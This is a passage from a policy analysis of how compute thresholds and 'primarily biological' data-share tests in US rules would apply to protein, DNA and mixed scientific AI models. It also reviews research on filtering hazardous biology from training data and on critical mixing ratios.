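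Whether a model is trained primarily on biological sequences also depends on what the regulator counts. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on proteins, English text and computer code. Each protein is 200 letters long, and each letter is one token and one byte. A token of text or code is four bytes. The developer trains on the proteins five times, as xTrimoPGLM's developers did on average, and on the text and code twice.

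| What the regulator counts | Proteins | English text | Code | Proteins' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (proteins, documents, files) | 2 billion | 400 million | 200 million | 77% |
| Bytes | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 14% |
| Tokens in the dataset | 400 billion | 350 billion | 250 billion | 40% |
| Tokens processed in training | 2 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 63% |

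The model processes a total of 3.2 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^12, or about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At that level, whether the model meets the threshold in either the executive order or the Treasury rule depends on whether it was trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Every token uses the same amount of compute, so the last row also shows each kind of data's share of the compute.

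The model's training data is mostly biological when measured by records or by compute, but mostly non-biological when measured by bytes. Proteins make up the largest share of the dataset's tokens, but not a majority. Whether the model was trained primarily on biological sequences therefore depends on how the regulator defines "primarily".

Now suppose the developer trains the model on another trillion tokens of conversation to make it a better assistant. This adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $400,000 at 2024 prices. Proteins still account for 63% of the compute if only pre-training counts, but their share drops to 48% if all training counts. In that case, an American could invest in the model's Chinese developer after simply notifying Treasury, even though the model has learned from the same proteins. The Commerce proposal defined training to include fine-tuning, although nothing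 in it required applying that definition to a share of data.

Developers can also change the number of tokens by choosing how many letters of a sequence go into each one, and some models use several. If this model used four letters per token, its protein data would come to 100 billion tokens instead of 400 billion, and the proteins' share of the pre-training compute would fall from 63% to 29%.

It is unclear which kinds of data count as "biological sequence data". A protein's three-dimensional structure is not a sequence, although ProstT5 and some other models convert structures into strings of letters. Epoch AI's database of biological models also includes models trained on images of cells and on measurements of how well proteins work. *AI and Biosecurity* (2024), a proposal for regulating biological models, avoids the question about structures by referring to "sequence and/or structure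 data".

If a law combines a data share with a compute threshold, training compute seems the best basis for measuring the share. A developer who uses the 6ND formula already knows how many tokens the model processed and only needs to break that number down by source. Unlike dataset size, compute also reflects how often the model saw each part of the data. But a developer could still get below 50% by adding text, and any test based on share exempts a model trained on a great deal of biological data if most of its training used other data.

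A model trained only on biological sequences has a biological share of 100% under any counting method. Most of the models in Epoch AI's 2024 survey were of this kind.

### Which biological models cross the thresholds

Many biological models exist, but very few are near these thresholds. Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred in early 2024, and its database held 368 by June 2025. In 2026, after a much wider search that relied heavily on AI to screen papers, it counted 1,196 released since September 2024. These counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the methods differ and the latest count also includes some large language models. They do show that a broad rule on biological AI would affect many developers.

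Universities made most of the 1,196 models. Companies were far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable. Epoch AI had limited insight into what drug and biotechnology companies develop in-house. The United States and China together accounted for most of the models.

Most models trained primarily on biological sequences have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, a model with 3 billion parameters would have to process more than 5 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, over five times as many as xTrimoPGLM processed. Epoch AI found compute figures for only a small subset of the models, ranging from about 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP.

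Few models are therefore known to have passed 10^23 FLOP. ESM2-15B narrowly missed it, at about 9 × 10^22. xTrimoPGLM-100B passed it in 2023, but a US reporting duty would not normally have applied to its Chinese developers. Two models have since used more compute. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Arc Institute, took about 2 × 10^24 to train on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA. These are the two purely biological models most likely to have crossed Treasury's threshold, but both are American and that rule is about investment in China.

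The largest published biological models have approached the thresholds much more slowly than the early trend suggested. If their training compute had kept growing eight- to tenfold a year after xTrimoPGLM, it would have reached about 5 × 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Evo 2, released that year, used about a twentieth of that. A drug company could have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

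Fine-tuning could put many more developers above the threshold. About one in five of the models in the 2026 count are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of them build on Meta's ESM-2 family. Epoch AI's database counts a base model's training compute toward the total for any model built from it. If a law did the same, a laboratory that adapted Evo 2 on a single chip would have a model above the 10^23 threshold. The Commerce proposal counted fine-tuning as training but did not address this case.

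### Whether a compute threshold suits biology

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models but are unsure about them in biology, where they offer only "initial thoughts". They think a threshold for a particular field makes sense if risk in that field rises with compute and the threshold doesn't cover too many developers.

They are most doubtful about a compute threshold for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2. Researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools as they have for language models, and the tools' capabilities depend much more on data quality. The tools also take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers. They think a threshold could make sense for broader models trained on a lot of sequence data, such as ESM3, although there is little research on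 how those models scale either.

There is some evidence that scale helps these broader models. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that protein language models had benefited greatly from more parameters and more compute. xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained with nearly seven times as much compute as ESM2-15B, did better on most benchmark tasks. The comparison does not isolate compute, because the two models also differed in design and training data. The tasks measured general skill with proteins, not the ability to make a virus more dangerous.

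By 2026, Epoch AI had concluded that compute did not appear to be the main bottleneck for biological models and that progress depended more on the availability and quality of data. It also said compute might matter even less for capabilities that people could misuse. The growth rates in its earlier survey are consistent with this. Compute was growing at least eightfold a year, while the protein database UniProtKB grew by about 7% in a year and MGnify, which is much larger but less detailed, grew by 20%. At the time, the public databases still held about ten times as many protein sequences as the leading models had used. But once developers have used up the useful data, they can spend extra compute only on larger models or further passes over the same sequences.

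The best argument for a biological threshold is that most developers in this field don't examine the risks unless required to. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 count had a documented risk assessment from before their release, and 60% of those were large language models, which leaves about a dozen biological models out of more than a thousand. If developers had to notify the government when training above 10^23 operations, it would at least know who was training the largest models. The requirement would be a small burden because so few models are that large. It would also be easier to administer than most alternatives, as one of Treasury's commenters said of compute thresholds in general.

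The threshold would also leave out most of the models that deserve attention. Epoch AI found that 38 of the models in its count used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, mostly for work on pathogens. Biological models are typically small, so few if any of these are likely to be near 10^23 operations. Evo 2 used about twenty times that much compute, although its developers deliberately left some viral data out of its training. Ranking by compute makes Evo 2 look far more worrying than a small model trained entirely on influenza. A lower threshold would not correct that order and would just add hundreds of university models that have nothing to do with pathogens.

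*AI and Biosecurity* proposes a different way to choose models. It would start with two categories. The first is biological models trained on very large amounts of data with very large amounts of compute, for example 10^26 operations. The second is biological models trained with less compute but on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. Evo 2 used about a fiftieth of 10^26 operations. With a threshold of 10^26, the first category would be empty for now, and a regulator would have to identify the models that matter by the kind of data they were trained on.

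## Models that hold hazardous data without being mostly made of it

A developer can train a model on a great deal of biology without training it "primarily" on biological sequence data. The sequences may be a minority of a much larger mixture. The model may also learn from biology that the phrase "biological sequence data" leaves out, such as research papers, protein structures and laboratory measurements. Lawmakers could cover more of the mixed datasets by lowering the required share of sequence data, but the definition would still exclude these other kinds of data.

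### Dilution

Epoch AI described the dilution gap in early 2024, while the executive order was in force. Its argument begins with the number of known proteins. The public databases overlap, so Epoch AI added up only the parts that don't, which gave about 7 billion sequences. It assumed an average length of 200 amino acids and one token for each:

7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically processes around 10 trillion tokens. If these included every known protein, proteins would make up 1.4 trillion of them, or 14%.

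This model would have used a hundred times the compute in the order's biological threshold, but that threshold would not apply, because 14% is not "primarily". The general threshold of 10^26 would not apply either, because the model would have used only a tenth of that. A company that trained a model only on protein data, with a fiftieth of this model's compute, would have had to report it.

The argument still holds under some changes to its assumptions. If the developer trained on the proteins five times, as xTrimoPGLM's developers did on average, proteins would still be only about 45% of the tokens processed. DNA is a bigger problem, because the calculation leaves it out. Evo 2 processed about 9 trillion letters of DNA, and adding that many at one letter per token would take biological data past 50%. So a general-purpose model could be trained on every known protein without biological data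 becoming the majority. To include as much DNA as Evo 2 processed and stay below 50%, its developer would also have to pack several letters into each token or add more text.

Viral proteins alone would be a tiny share of a large model's training data. About 2% of UniProtKB's 252 million entries are viral, or some 5 million proteins. At 200 letters each, they come to 1 billion tokens, which is 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set. A law that replaced "primarily" with "at least 1%" would still not cover a model trained on all of them.

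The gap exists only in laws that set a lower threshold for biology, and only for models between that threshold and the general one. The EU's AI Act has no lower threshold for biology, so below 10^25 operations it treats models trained mostly on biological data the same as models trained on a mix.

### Mixed-data models and their proportions

Epoch AI's real example was Galactica, Meta's language model for science. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was trained on 106 billion tokens of data, repeated just over four times. For the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, the 6ND formula gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the order's biological threshold. The data included UniProt and RefSeq, a database of reference genomes.

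Galactica is a weak example of dilution, however, because so little of its data was biological sequences. UniProt supplied 0.6 billion tokens and RefSeq 0.1 billion, together about 0.7% of the total, and some of those tokens are English descriptions of the proteins. Taylor and colleagues used only about 550,000 of the 227 million proteins then available, so that the model would not favour natural sequences over natural language, and noted that future work could relax this limit. Galactica still shows that a model can pass 10^23 FLOP with biological sequences in its data and not meet the test.

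NatureLM, a family of models from Microsoft Research, was trained on far more biological data. Two of its three versions began as ordinary language models, which the researchers trained further on 143 billion tokens. *Nature Language Model* (2025) breaks these tokens down into 45% proteins, 19% RNA, 14% DNA, 10% text, 9% mixtures of two kinds of data, and 3% small molecules. Biological sequences therefore make up at least 78% of this data, so it seems clearly to count as "primarily" biological.

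But the test does not cover NatureLM either. The version with 8 billion parameters began as Meta's Llama 3 8B. One pass over the 143 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the biological threshold. If the regulator adds Meta's earlier compute, the total rises to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold. But Llama 3 8B had already processed about 15 trillion tokens, so the biological share drops below 1%. The model meets the test only if the regulator calculates the share from the second stage of training alone and the compute from both stages. A law could specify this method, but neither the order nor the Commerce proposal did.

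Microsoft's researchers trained the smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. They used 300 billion tokens of text and then the scientific data, so biological sequences make up about a quarter of all the data it was trained on.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has built larger mixed models. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports training Qwen3, a Chinese language model, on a further 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. The formula gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for this stage. The scientific tokens came mainly from web pages and PDF documents, so most of them are text about science. The successor, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports additional training on 6 trillion tokens of text and of images paired with text, which also comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Both models handle protein and DNA sequences, but sequences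 are probably a small minority of their training data.

These two models also show how dilution matters under the rule still in force. Intern-S1-Pro started from Intern-S1, so their combined training compute is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding Qwen3. If the full total is below 10^25, the model falls in the range where Treasury's data-share test decides the outcome. An American could then invest in a Chinese company that built such a model and would only have to notify Treasury, because most of the data was not biological sequences.

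| Model and what the regulator counts | Compute (FLOP) | Biological sequences | Result under the order's biological test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hypothetical model | 10^25 | 14% | share too low |
| Galactica-120B | 3 × 10^23 | under 1% | share too low |
| NatureLM 8B, second stage only | 7 × 10^21 | at least 78% | compute too low |
| NatureLM 8B, with Llama 3 | 7 × 10^23 | under 1% | share too low |
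| NatureLM 1B, all training | 3 × 10^21 | about 25% | both too low |
| Intern-S1-Pro, latest stage only | 8 × 10^23 | probably a small minority | share probably too low |

Smaller adaptations are even further from the thresholds. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChatNT, a conversational model that learned 18 kinds of biological task from 361 million tokens of English and DNA. Even a model with 10 billion parameters would need only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for one pass over that much data, roughly 1/5,000 of the order's threshold. A compute threshold can cover models like this only if it also counts the compute used to train the underlying language model, and then the biological share of the training data is close to zero.

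None of these models matches the one Epoch AI describes, a large general-purpose model with a substantial minority of sequences in its training data. The nearest is an earlier language model, mentioned in *Nature Language Model*, that was trained on about 90% text and 10% scientific data. But adding biological data to a general training mixture is getting easier. *TheBioCollection* (2026) presents a collection of biological data that is meant for language models and large enough for pre-training, and it criticises earlier projects for concentrating on a model instead of the data. With a ready-made collection, a developer could add biological data without first assembling the data from dozens of databases.

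### Biology that is not a sequence

The second gap would remain even if a law covered any model whose training data was at least 1% biological sequences. Suppose a developer used 10^24 FLOP to train a language model only on virology papers. Papers are English text, so the share of biological sequence data would be close to zero. The executive order would not have required the developer to report this run, but it would have required a report from someone who used the same compute to train a model on plant proteins.

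Galactica's training data included 23 billion tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, 5 billion from biomedical abstracts, and a little over 1 billion from the preprint servers for biology and medicine. Together, these sources made up about 27% of its training data and had more than forty times as many tokens as the sequence databases UniProt and RefSeq. Most of what Galactica learned about biology therefore came from the papers.

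Specialised models also depend on data that are not sequences. The most widely used training dataset in Epoch AI's 2026 count was the Protein Data Bank, which holds three-dimensional protein structures. It was used to train 159 of the 1,009 models with known training data, compared with 93 for UniProt. Structures are scarce because researchers have to determine them by experiment. The Protein Data Bank had only 213,000 when Epoch AI examined it in 2024, so it would add very little to any count of tokens.

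Another omission is annotations, which are notes on what a protein does, where in the cell it works and what it binds to. Epoch AI points out that protein sequences are abundant but that the functions of only a much smaller subset are known in detail. A model can learn from unannotated sequences which letters tend to occur together, but it takes annotations to connect those letters to a function that a person might ask about.

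Developers also blur the boundary between sequences and text by turning one into the other. For NatureLM, Microsoft's researchers used software to find the names of proteins and molecules in scientific papers, then inserted the corresponding strings of letters into the sentences, so the resulting text is part biological sequence and part English. For Intern-S1-Pro, the Shanghai team rewrote database tables as grammatical prose, phrased the same concept as dozens of different instructions, and had a language model write out chains of reasoning for answers that had been bare numbers. Each of these steps adds English around the same biological facts, which lowers the share of sequence data. The team did this to make the model learn better, and nothing suggests they were avoiding a law.

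A broader definition, such as "biological data", would cover medical textbooks, ecology and much of the web, and the regulator would have to decide whether an article about a flu season counts. Software can easily recognise sequences, so the order's narrow wording gave developers a test they could apply, but it left out most of the ways people write about biology.

### Why only biology got a separate threshold

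The executive order also addressed chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but it set no lower compute threshold for models trained on data about them. This is probably because a test based on the share of one kind of data in training requires data that are easy to recognise and a group of sizeable models trained mostly on them, and biology had both in 2023.

Models learn about nuclear physics from papers, textbooks and websites written in the same English as everything else, with no special notation to count. Computer code is easy to recognise, but nearly every language model learns from it, and almost all of it is harmless. Code made up about 7% of Galactica's data. A lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on code would have applied to ordinary programming assistants, and it would have missed general-purpose models that learned to find security flaws from the code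 in a broader mixture.

Chemistry comes closest to biology. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, and small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 count. But there is much less data on small molecules than on proteins. NatureLM's training included 4.2 billion tokens of small molecules and 65.2 billion of proteins. A model with 10 billion parameters would have to process those 4.2 billion tokens about 400 times to reach 10^23 FLOP. A share test for chemistry with the same threshold would probably not have applied to anyone.

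For these hazards the order therefore relied on its general threshold of 10^26 operations, assuming that a model must be very large before its training data makes it dangerous. Virology papers, like chemistry textbooks, enter that data as text. In effect, the order treated biology learned from text as part of the general risk and biology learned from sequences as a special one.

### Whether a mixed-data model can match a specialised one

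Diluting biological data with other data is a serious gap only if the resulting model is good at biology. Epoch AI wrote that models trained on a minority of biological data "may match or exceed" smaller models trained only on biological data, but it did not test this.

#### Reasons for doubt

*Intern-S1-Pro* warns that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause "negative transfer", where learning one makes the model worse at the other. Its developers put different instructions in front of each kind during training to keep them apart. Microsoft's researchers had a related problem with NatureLM. They gave the model new tokens for amino acids and other scientific units, which started out as random numbers, and training everything at once tended to make the model unstable and damage its language skills. They therefore trained only the new tokens at first.

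Tokenisation, the way software divides data into tokens, is a second difficulty. The usual method for language models suits common English words but may cut a protein or a molecule into arbitrary pieces. A single character can also have unrelated meanings. *Intern-S1* gives the example of the letter C, which can be part of a DNA sequence, a carbon atom in a molecular formula, or an answer in a multiple-choice test. If the model stores one representation for all three, the most common use will dominate. The Shanghai team dealt with this by detecting scientific strings automatically and giving them separate tokens. *Lost in Tokenization* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether scientific language models understand biological sequences.

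Predicting what comes next from what came before, as most language models do, may also suit text better than molecules. Amino acids that are far apart in a protein's sequence can touch when it folds, so a model that fills gaps using the sequence on both sides has more information to use. NatureLM handles many scientific tasks as written instructions and responses. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) makes the broader objection that using natural language as the intermediary for every task limits what such a model can do.

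#### Reasons for belief

Unlike a model trained only on biological sequences, a model trained on both text and sequences can connect what it has read about a protein with the protein's sequence. It can also take requests in English. General-purpose models are much larger, too. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs, so a frontier model that used 1% of its training compute on biology would match them in biological training compute.

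Larger models seem to perform better. *Nature Language Model* compared its three versions on 22 kinds of task and found clear improvement with size on 18. Some of that improvement may come from the versions' different starting points, since the smallest was built from scratch and the other two started from different existing language models.

#### Results on the same benchmarks

Galactica gives the least encouraging evidence. Taylor and colleagues tested it on 51 proteins after removing every sequence at least 50% identical to them from the training data. The largest version had a perplexity of 17.3, where random guessing would score 20, and a version with about a hundredth of the parameters scored 17.6. On randomly chosen proteins, which could closely resemble ones in the training data, the largest version scored 5.5. xTrimoPGLM scored 10.8 under a similar limit on resemblance, but on different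 proteins and on the easier task of filling gaps. Galactica had apparently learned to recognise relatives of proteins it had seen but little about proteins in general. Its developers blamed the small number of proteins in the data, so the result is better evidence against training on a tiny share of protein sequences than against mixing sequences with other data.

NatureLM was trained on far more sequences and came much closer to matching specialised models. The table compares its largest version with the best specialised model that Microsoft's researchers listed for each task. The protein scores are the fraction of correct answers. The DNA scores are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

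| Task | NatureLM, largest version | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Is a protein stable? | 0.723 | 0.583 |
| Is a protein soluble? | 0.698 | 0.744 |
| Do two human proteins interact? | 0.776 | 0.881 |
| Do two yeast proteins interact? | 0.586 | 0.661 |
| Does this DNA contain a promoter (where a cell starts reading a gene)? | 0.835 | 0.881 |
| Does it contain the core of a promoter? | 0.602 | 0.716 |
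| Does a gene-regulating protein bind here? | 0.560 | 0.701 |

NatureLM wins one of the seven tasks and loses the other six, some narrowly. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because a single NatureLM model did all the tasks while the leading protein models were trained separately for each. A regulator would still conclude that the mixed model is a capable biological model, but that anyone who needs the best result on a particular task would usually choose a specialised one.

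*Intern-S1-Pro* reports the opposite result, that a generalist "could be better" than a specialised model. On 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5, against 39.2 for the specialised model Biology-Instruction. Both were trained on the same underlying biological data, although the Shanghai team had rewritten it in more fluent English for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of the tasks, but nearly half of its overall lead came from two of them, predicting how brightly a protein glows and what reaction an enzyme carries out. It scored much lower at sorting RNA into families, with 34.5 against 63.1.

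This is good evidence that a larger general model can learn more from the same biological data. But the specialised model was apparently also a language model adapted to biology, so the result doesn't show that Intern-S1-Pro would beat a protein model such as ESM-2.

General-purpose models do poorly on the same benchmark when their developers have not trained them to work with sequences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models at the beginning of 2026, averaged 10.2 and 12.0. On a different test, in which models interpret microscope images, form hypotheses and propose experiments, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0, ahead of Intern-S1-Pro's 63.3, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.4. A model can evidently reason well about biology in words and pictures but be poor at reading a sequence. A test based on sequence data would not account for the first ability, even if it solved dilution.

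Epoch AI's premise is therefore plausible but only partly supported. Mixed models come close to specialised ones on several tasks and beat them on a few, provided that their developers include enough sequences and handle them carefully. The evidence lacks a comparison between a leading protein model and a frontier language model whose training data is, say, one-tenth sequences. The published benchmarks also measure ordinary biological skills, so a model's rank on them is weak evidence about its potential for misuse.

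A general-purpose model may not need to match a specialised one, because it can run one as a tool. Epoch AI's 2026 database includes research agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of a scientific task and can run other models as part of it. A language model that can run ESM-2 can use what ESM-2 learned from millions of proteins, even if its own training data contained none.

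## How much hazardous data a model needs to become capable

A legislator writing a rule about training data could base it on the share of the data that is hazardous, the total amount of hazardous data, or whether certain kinds of data are present at all. The best choice is the measure that best predicts what a model learns. To study this, some researchers remove one kind of data and see which abilities get worse, while others vary how much of one kind a model is trained on.

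Nobody has published an experiment that trains large models on varying amounts of dangerous pathogen data and measures how dangerous they become. The evidence comes from safer substitutes, such as ordinary benchmarks about viruses, quiz questions on topics close to biological weapons, medical exams and biographies of fictional people.

### Removing viruses from biological models

EvolutionaryScale trained a version of its protein model ESM3 without viral proteins, which made it noticeably worse on benchmarks related to viruses. The Arc Institute excluded a narrower group from Evo 2's training data, the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including animals and plants). Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Later training on withheld viral sequences restored part of this ability, which suggests that the missing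 data had caused the weakness. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites the effects of both exclusions as early evidence that data on human viruses is important for dangerous capabilities, and bases its risk tiers for pathogen data on this idea.

Neither a compute threshold nor a data-share test would detect these differences. If a developer excludes viral data from a protein model, the training data is still 100% biological, and the developer can use as much compute as before. Viral data is also a small part of the available data, so a developer can greatly change a model's capabilities involving viruses while hardly changing the size of the dataset.

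The Evo 2 result also suggests that data on related organisms is a poor substitute for data on the hazardous ones. The training data still included the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, but the model did not learn enough from them about the viruses that infect people.

These experiments show that the kind of data matters. They don't show how much viral data a model needs to become capable. They also can't show whether viral data's share of the training data matters more than its total amount, because removing every viral sequence reduces both to zero. The benchmarks measure general skill with viral sequences, which is only indirect evidence about misuse.

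### Removing hazardous text from language models

Researchers have run more controlled tests with language models by training pairs that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compiled 6,178 terms typical of papers on topics such as dual-use virology and removed every document that contained at least two of them. In a milder version, they used a small classifier during the final stage of training to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

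To measure the effect, they used questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

| Filter | Removed in main stage | Removed in final stage | Hazard-related questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with a review in the final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

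Guessing would score about 25%, so the unfiltered model was 14.7 points above chance. The keyword filter removed two-thirds of that margin and lowered the model's score on general tests by about half a point. With the milder filter, the general score rose.

Every model processed 550 billion tokens, because the researchers reused a little of the remaining text to replace what they had removed. Training each one therefore took the same compute, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a regulator could not distinguish the models by compute alone.

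The text that taught the unfiltered model about these topics was probably well under 8% of the data. In one test, only 44% of the documents flagged by the keyword list were about the hazardous topics. When the researchers added the reviewing model and set it to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. A model like this would fall far short of a test for data that is "primarily" hazardous, and would not meet even a 10% threshold.

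O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering reduced general ability only slightly, but their tests covered a limited range of biology. They tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous topics. Their results therefore don't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to someone developing a vaccine.

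Quiz scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. On the original WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but a further experiment suggests that some of the problem remained. They trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the hazardous topics, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions. A difference of a few points on such a test may therefore reflect better guessing.

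The evidence on durability is stronger. The filtered models resisted relearning the hazardous topics through further training on about 300 million tokens of text about them, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. That is only about 0.05% of what the models had originally processed, but the result suggests that a developer who leaves a subject out of pre-training can't easily restore it with a few documents.

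#### Anthropic's filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect. Researchers at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and their model's score on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model lost 2.9 of those points. Scores on tests of general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Anthropic did not publish what fraction of the data it removed, so the result is of little use for estimating how much hazardous text a model needs to become capable.

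The study shows how hard hazardous text is to define. The researchers built six classifiers and tested them on documents written by a language model. The best was a version of Claude with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged in the real data, the combined filter failed. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think the real documents differed from the artificial ones and that harm is too nuanced to capture in simple instructions. A regulator who defined hazardous text in a statute would face the same difficulty and would not be able to test several definitions first.

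#### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous information often appears in documents that are mostly about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the models good at neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

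After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to using 1/30 of the compute. By the usual formula for training compute, and assuming about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train. After token filtering, it performed in medicine like a model trained with about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology scores fell slightly, while its results in other sciences and the humanities held up.

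This shows regulators how wrong a compute figure can be for a single subject. Ignoring algorithmic progress causes a tenfold error over a few years, but here the content of the data changed effective compute by a factor of thousands in one field and left it almost unchanged in the others.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A filter will always miss some examples. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately increasing the errors by a small amount made the filter much less effective.

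Some companies already filter their data, but outsiders can rarely tell how. In the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI says it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pre-training data. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Two models with the same published compute could therefore differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens, and nobody outside the companies would know which had more.

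### The critical mixing ratio

To separate the effects of share and amount, researchers need to control both exactly. This is easiest with invented facts, which a model can't have learned anywhere else. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, generated biographies of 320,000 fictional people and mixed them with educational web pages. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer. After training, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and counted how often it completed the fact correctly.

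For a small model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, the results were:

| Biographies' share of the tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Raising the share from 10% to 20% left the model scoring no better than guessing, which gets about 0.4%. At 40%, the model recalled two facts in five. Gu and colleagues call the share at which recall starts to rise sharply the critical mixing ratio.

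Longer training barely helped below that point. At a share of 20%, the model recalled almost none of the biographies even after the run was extended to 512 billion tokens, by which time it had seen each one about 3,000 times.

In another comparison, they kept the amount of biographical data constant and changed only the quantity of web text around it:

| Biographies' share | All tokens | Biography tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Facts recalled |
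|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | 12.8 billion | 2.7 × 10^19 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 12.8 billion | 1.3 × 10^19 | 39.7% |
| 80% | 16 billion | 12.8 billion | 6.7 × 10^18 | 87.1% |

All three models processed the same number of biography tokens, so a rule based on the total amount would not distinguish between them. A compute threshold would rank them in reverse order, because the model trained with the most compute learned the least. Only the biographies' share of the training data predicts how much each model learned. This is the best evidence for a data-share test, and it means that diluting data can keep a model from learning it.

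#### Why the threshold depends on model size

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to the model's limited capacity. Training pushes the model to reduce its average error, so it should use its capacity where that reduces the error most. If the facts appear too rarely, using the capacity for almost anything in the web text reduces the error more, and the model learns none of the facts.

Suppose that the error on web text falls with model size M as C + A × M^−α, where C, A and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. If biographies have a share r of the data, web text has a share 1 − r, and one more unit of capacity for web text reduces the average error by

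(1 − r) × αA × M^−(α+1)

One more unit of capacity for the biographies reduces it by r × p, where p is how often a given fact comes up within the biographies. The model starts to learn them when r × p becomes the larger of the two. For small r, the critical mixing ratio is therefore approximately

r* ≈ αA / (p × M^(α+1))

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from further training on it, and the biographies become worth learning at a lower share of the training data. In experiments, the frequency at which a fact had to appear to be learned varied inversely with model size to the power 1.15, close to the theoretical prediction of 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times as large would need only about a fourteenth of the frequency.

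The 70-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies when they made up about 30% of its training data. If the measured relationship held, a model with 7 billion parameters would need only about 0.2%, assuming it trained for long enough. A share of 1% would be too little for the small model but several times more than the large one would need.

This undermines any data-share test with a fixed percentage. "Primarily" might have been a reasonable standard for models with tens of millions of parameters. For a model thousands of times larger, it requires a share far above the one at which learning begins. A legislator could lower the percentage as models grow, but would need to know the exponent for the relevant kind of data, and nobody has measured it for virology.

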